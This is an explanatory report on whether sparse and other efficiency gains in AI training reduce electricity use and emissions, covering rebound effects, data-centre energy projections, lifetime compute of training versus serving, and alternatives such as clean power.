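A direct rebound requires both an improvement in efficiency and elastic demand, according to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025). Elasticity measures how strongly use responds to price. If the cost per unit falls by a factor of k and the elasticity is ε, use rises by a factor of k^ε and the total bill changes by a factor of k^(ε−1). For a method that halves the cost (k = 2):

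| Elasticity | Use | Total bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

### Training to a budget

Suppose a developer budgets $100 million for a training run and wants the best possible model. If a sparse method halves the cost of training any given model, the developer can afford twice as much training. Under the Chinchilla law, the best model for that budget then has about 1.4 times as many weights and is trained on about 1.4 times as much text. The bill is still $100 million and electricity use is about the same, which corresponds to the row with an elasticity of 1. If the better model attracts more investment, the next budget will be larger and the elasticity will exceed 1.

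According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), Meta found that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite significant efficiency gains, because those gains encouraged new uses of AI. This is Meta's account of its own growth, and the company could not observe how much electricity it would have used without the gains.

### Compute has grown faster than efficiency

Epoch AI has estimated how fast the main quantities have grown for frontier training runs:

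| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 1.4 times |
| Length of a training run | 1.26 to 1.5 times |
| Power drawn during training | 2.2 times |

Each year, training runs have used 4.5 times as much compute and done 1.4 times as much computation per unit of energy, so the energy per run has risen about 3.2 times. Power has risen only 2.1 to 2.6 times a year because longer runs spread that energy over more days. Growth in power therefore understates growth in electricity use. If the energy per run kept rising 3.2 times a year, a one-time halving would be cancelled in about seven months.

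Epoch AI expects the largest runs to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, but did not model whether anyone could supply that much power. The forecast assumes that the trend continues, but no known run since July 2025 has been larger than Grok 4's.

The growth rates show that efficiency has not kept up with demand, but not that efficiency caused the demand. If developers had kept their spending fixed, compute would have grown only about as fast as chips became cheaper, which Cottier and colleagues estimate was also about 1.4 times a year. It grew much faster because spending rose. Developers may have spent more because each dollar bought a more capable model, as in the Jevons paradox. They may also have spent more because of competition, rising revenue or investors' expectations, in which case they would have done so even with less efficient chips. Separating these explanations would require a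 comparison with an AI industry that had the same money but no efficiency gains.

Efficiency gains do not always lead to higher consumption. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* that although the industry grew through the 2010s, data centres' electricity use stayed nearly constant, mainly because of better cooling, power management and server use. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* warns against expecting the same again, because energy use will follow demand more closely as hardware and cooling approach their physical limits.

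Defenders of efficiency reply that training equally capable models would take far more electricity without it. Chips whose energy efficiency improves 1.4 times a year can do 5.4 times as many operations per unit of energy after five years, so a run of Grok 4's size on chips five years older would have needed over 1,600 GWh instead of 310 GWh. Getting more capable models for the same electricity is a good reason to value efficiency, but it is weaker evidence that efficiency has reduced electricity use, because a developer facing an electricity bill five times as high would probably have trained a smaller model.

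### When savings last

Savings from cheaper training last if demand is fixed. A hospital that needs a model to read one kind of scan may stop training once the model is accurate enough, and a cheaper method then lowers its bill. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) models fixed demand for data centres as a whole. Its high-efficiency case has the same demand for digital services as its central case, but with smaller and more efficient models and more computing outside data centres. Data centres then use 868 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 instead of 945, a saving of 8 per cent, and the saving reaches 15 per cent by 2035. If cheaper services raised electricity use in the high-efficiency case by 9 per cent in 2030, they would cancel that year's saving.

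Limited power prevents a rebound from raising total electricity use, but it doesn't make the total fall. A developer with a 100-megawatt grid connection can't draw more than 100 megawatts however efficient training becomes, and will probably use the power a sparse method saves for other work. Spencer and Singh report waits of five to ten years for grid connections in many places, and a shortage of memory for AI chips that could last until at least late 2027. The IEA bases its projections on server shipments. As long as buyers take every chip that factories can make, chip supply affects total electricity use more than training efficiency does.

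A carbon price would make each additional run slightly more expensive. At $100 per ton, the emissions that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4 would have cost about $15 million, or 3 per cent of the run's cost, which is unlikely to stop a developer from training a larger model. The carbon price would influence the choice of electricity more, because it would add about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to gas power, and power costs 8 to 20 cents. A binding limit on total emissions would be more effective against a rebound, since extra training would have to use cleaner power or displace emissions elsewhere.

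### Electricity and emissions of all data centres

Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to Spencer and Singh. The IEA's central projection for 2030 is 945 TWh, or about 3 per cent, and its cases range from 833 to 1,008 TWh. Data centres built around AI chips account for much of the growth. Their electricity use rose by 50 per cent in 2025, compared with 17 per cent for all data centres, and the IEA expects it to more than triple to 465 TWh by 2030. That implies they used at most about 155 TWh in 2025, or just under a third of the total, and would use about half in 2030.

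*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9 to 17 per cent of US electricity in 2030, up from roughly 5 per cent in 2025.

Emissions are less certain than electricity use. In November 2026, Harvard researchers published an estimate of emissions from 403 of the largest American data centres, which used about 82 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025. The estimate was 25.7 million metric tons of CO₂, more than Denmark's emissions, according to WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026), an Associated Press story. The United States has around 5,000 data centres, according to Kobie's *US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark* (2026), and the 403 do ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

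The June preprint of this study gave 45 million tons for the same 82 TWh because it used a higher carbon intensity, 0.545 kg per kWh, than the published version, where it works out at 0.31 kg. The lower figure fits the electricity mix better. Guidi and colleagues attribute 38 per cent of the electricity to gas and 15 per cent to coal. At roughly 0.4 kg per kWh for gas and 1 kg for coal, that mix would emit about 0.3 kg per kWh.

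*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) builds a worldwide inventory of AI-oriented data centres and estimates that running them emitted 20.4 million tons of CO₂e in 2024 and will emit 68.7 million in 2030 under current policies. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the IEA, projects that emissions from all data centres will be about 350 million tons in 2035, or 2 per cent of the electricity sector's emissions.

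These are mostly emissions from electricity. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that published carbon assessments rarely quantify emissions from manufacturing hardware. *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026) cites a life-cycle study of Google's TPUs that did. Per 10¹⁸ FLOPs, manufacture and construction caused 38 to 114 grams of CO₂e, about 11 per cent of the total, and electricity caused 316 to 929 grams. The share from manufacture and construction grows as the electricity gets cleaner.

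*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) includes manufacture in a long-term projection with a model of the economy and the climate. It starts from emissions of 220 million tons in 2020, chosen from published estimates that range from 38 to 330 million depending on what they count. This figure is probably too high for AI, because it uses the emissions of all data centres as a proxy for those of the AI sector. It is more than ten times Xie and colleagues' figure for 2024, and manufacture could explain only a small part of the gap. The paper assumes that the energy data centres use per computation falls by 7.8 per cent each year, so their electricity use would rise if demand for computation grew by more than about 8.5 per cent a year. The compute used for frontier training has grown far faster than that.

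### How much of this is training

Sparse training can reduce only the part of these totals that goes to training, and estimates of that part vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs, experiments and inference each account for about a third of AI's power demand. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) puts inference at 80 to 90 per cent of AI computing power, whereas *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) says it uses a minority of the energy. Spencer and Singh write that the balance has "shifted decisively from training to inference", but add that companies don't publish how they divide their capacity.

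Ten billion text queries a day, at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1 per cent of the electricity data centres consume. Most AI electricity must therefore go to something other than short chats, such as training, video, or agents that work through long tasks. This makes it harder to tell whether cheaper training lowers total energy use.

Applied to about 150 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2025, the estimates give very different amounts for training:

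| Estimate | Training and experiments | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | about two thirds | 100 TWh |
| *From Barrier to Bridge* | more than half | over 75 TWh |
| *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* | 10 to 20% | 15 to 30 TWh |

If every training run and experiment used half as much electricity and nobody trained more as a result, this would save 8 to 50 TWh a year, or 2 to 10 per cent of the electricity that all data centres use.

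### A model's cost over its lifetime

For a single model, the number of operations shows when use overtakes training. Training a dense model takes about 6ND FLOPs. Using it requires only the forward pass, at about 2N FLOPs for each token served, whether the model reads or writes that token. If it serves T tokens before the developer retires it, the lifetime total is

6 · N · D + 2 · N · T

A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train. Serving 100 trillion tokens takes 2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 100 × 10¹² = 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 2.2 times as many. Whatever the size of the model, serving takes as many FLOPs as training when the number of tokens served is three times the number used in training (T = 3D), which here is 45 trillion.

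A popular chatbot can pass that point quickly. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, according to a press report that Spencer and Singh cite. If each prompt and its answer totaled 1,000 tokens, ChatGPT would process 45 trillion tokens in 18 days. *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* estimates that GPT-4 answered 1.4 trillion queries, and that its training emissions, spread over those queries, were 10 to 100 times lower than the emissions from answering them.

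The formula leaves out two things. Generating text one token at a time uses chips less efficiently than training does, so an operation often takes more energy and costs more money in use than in training. The formula also omits experiments, which would raise training's share. If research used four times as much compute as the final run in this example, at the low end of what Denain and Wu found, it would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, more than serving 100 trillion tokens. Estimates of training's share may differ partly because some count experiments and others don't.

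### Saving on use instead of training

A sparse model that takes as much compute to train as a dense one can still lower the lifetime bill. When Jin and colleagues matched a dense model with a 50 per cent sparse one on quality and training compute, the dense model had 1.34 times as many weights as the sparse model had at the end of training. At 80 per cent sparsity, their schedule implies that the dense model would have twice as many.

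Applied to the 70-billion-weight example, again with 100 trillion tokens served, those ratios give:

| Model | Non-zero weights | Training FLOPs | FLOPs in use | Lifetime saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 14.0 × 10²⁴ | none |
| 50% sparse | 52 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 10.4 × 10²⁴ | 17% |
| 80% sparse | 35 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 34% |

The savings are theoretical and assume that the hardware skips every zero in training and in use. If it can't skip them in training, the sparse models take more compute to train. A run that ends at 80 per cent sparsity would execute about 2.5 times as many FLOPs as the table shows, or 9.5 × 10²⁴ more, which exceeds the 7 × 10²⁴ saved in use. The model would have to serve about 135 trillion tokens to offset the extra training compute.

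Skipping weights is somewhat easier when running a model than when training it. Memory traffic mainly limits speed when a chip generates text for only a few users at once, and a compact format such as 2:4 reduces that traffic even if the arithmetic gets no faster. Mozaffari found that models trained with SLoPe also run faster than dense ones.

A mixture-of-experts model saves compute in both training and use, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. If such a model matches a dense one with seven times as many active parameters, both terms of the lifetime formula fall to one-seventh.

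Making models more efficient to run can also cause a rebound. Spencer and Singh report that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. Over about a year, the major providers' active users tripled, and newer tasks such as video generation and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. Agents can also run without a person waiting for the result, which weakens a natural limit on demand.

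### Other ways to cut the bill

Sparsity competes with remedies that are often easier to apply. The sizes below come from different baselines, so they show only rough magnitudes:

| Remedy | What it reduces | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 2:4 weight sparsity (SLoPe) | Training time | up to 20% |
| Mixture-of-experts | Training FLOPs at equal quality | 60 to 86% |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | Time for matrix multiplication | up to 50% |
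| Chips one year newer | Energy per operation | about 29% |
| Better cooling and power supply (PUE from 1.6 to 1.2) | Electricity of the whole site | about 25% |
| Power grids on a path to net zero | AI emissions in 2030 | 30% |

Lower precision works with ordinary dense matrices. The 50 per cent saving is the most that the H100's peak speeds allow, and a whole run saves less. A developer can also combine lower precision with a mixture of experts, as DeepSeek did for V3.

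*Better data* reduces D in the 6ND formula. If careful selection let a model reach the same quality on half as much text, training would take half the operations, on any chip and without special software. Spencer and Singh cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance has halved about every eight months. That estimate covers progress in models and algorithms generally and doesn't isolate the effect of data. A sparse training method that halved training compute once would equal about eight months of this progress.

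More efficient data centres offer little to the largest developers, which already have them. Spencer and Singh report that the average PUE in 2025 was 1.13 for the biggest class of data centres and 1.89 for those that companies run for themselves. Owners can't easily improve old buildings, because a building's design fixes most of its efficiency.

The location of a data centre can change the emissions from training the same model. Among the ten states with the highest data-centre emissions, the preprint by Guidi and colleagues gives carbon intensities from 0.44 kg per kWh in Oregon to 1.035 in Wyoming. These levels are doubtful, since the preprint's national figure is too high for its fuel mix, but moving a run from a coal-heavy grid to one with much hydropower clearly lowers its calculated emissions. The real reduction may be smaller, because these figures are regional averages, and if a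 region has no clean power to spare, a new data centre there may cause a gas plant to run more. A Cornell University study described in Marshall (2025), *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom*, recommends building in states with plentiful renewable resources.

Clean power has a larger and better-defined effect. If grids follow a path to net-zero emissions by 2050, Xie and colleagues estimate that AI data centres will emit 48.3 million tons in 2030 instead of 68.7 million. A cleaner grid doesn't change emissions from data centres' own fossil-fuel generators, however. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. At the United Nations climate talks in November 2026, Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union launched a voluntary pledge to run data centres on clean power, WGAU reports.

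Clean power avoids the rebound that efficiency can cause, because it doesn't make training cheaper. A developer who switches from gas to wind also cuts the emissions of every later run, however large. A sparse method can lower both the cost and the emissions of training a given model, but its effect on total emissions depends on how the developer uses the savings.
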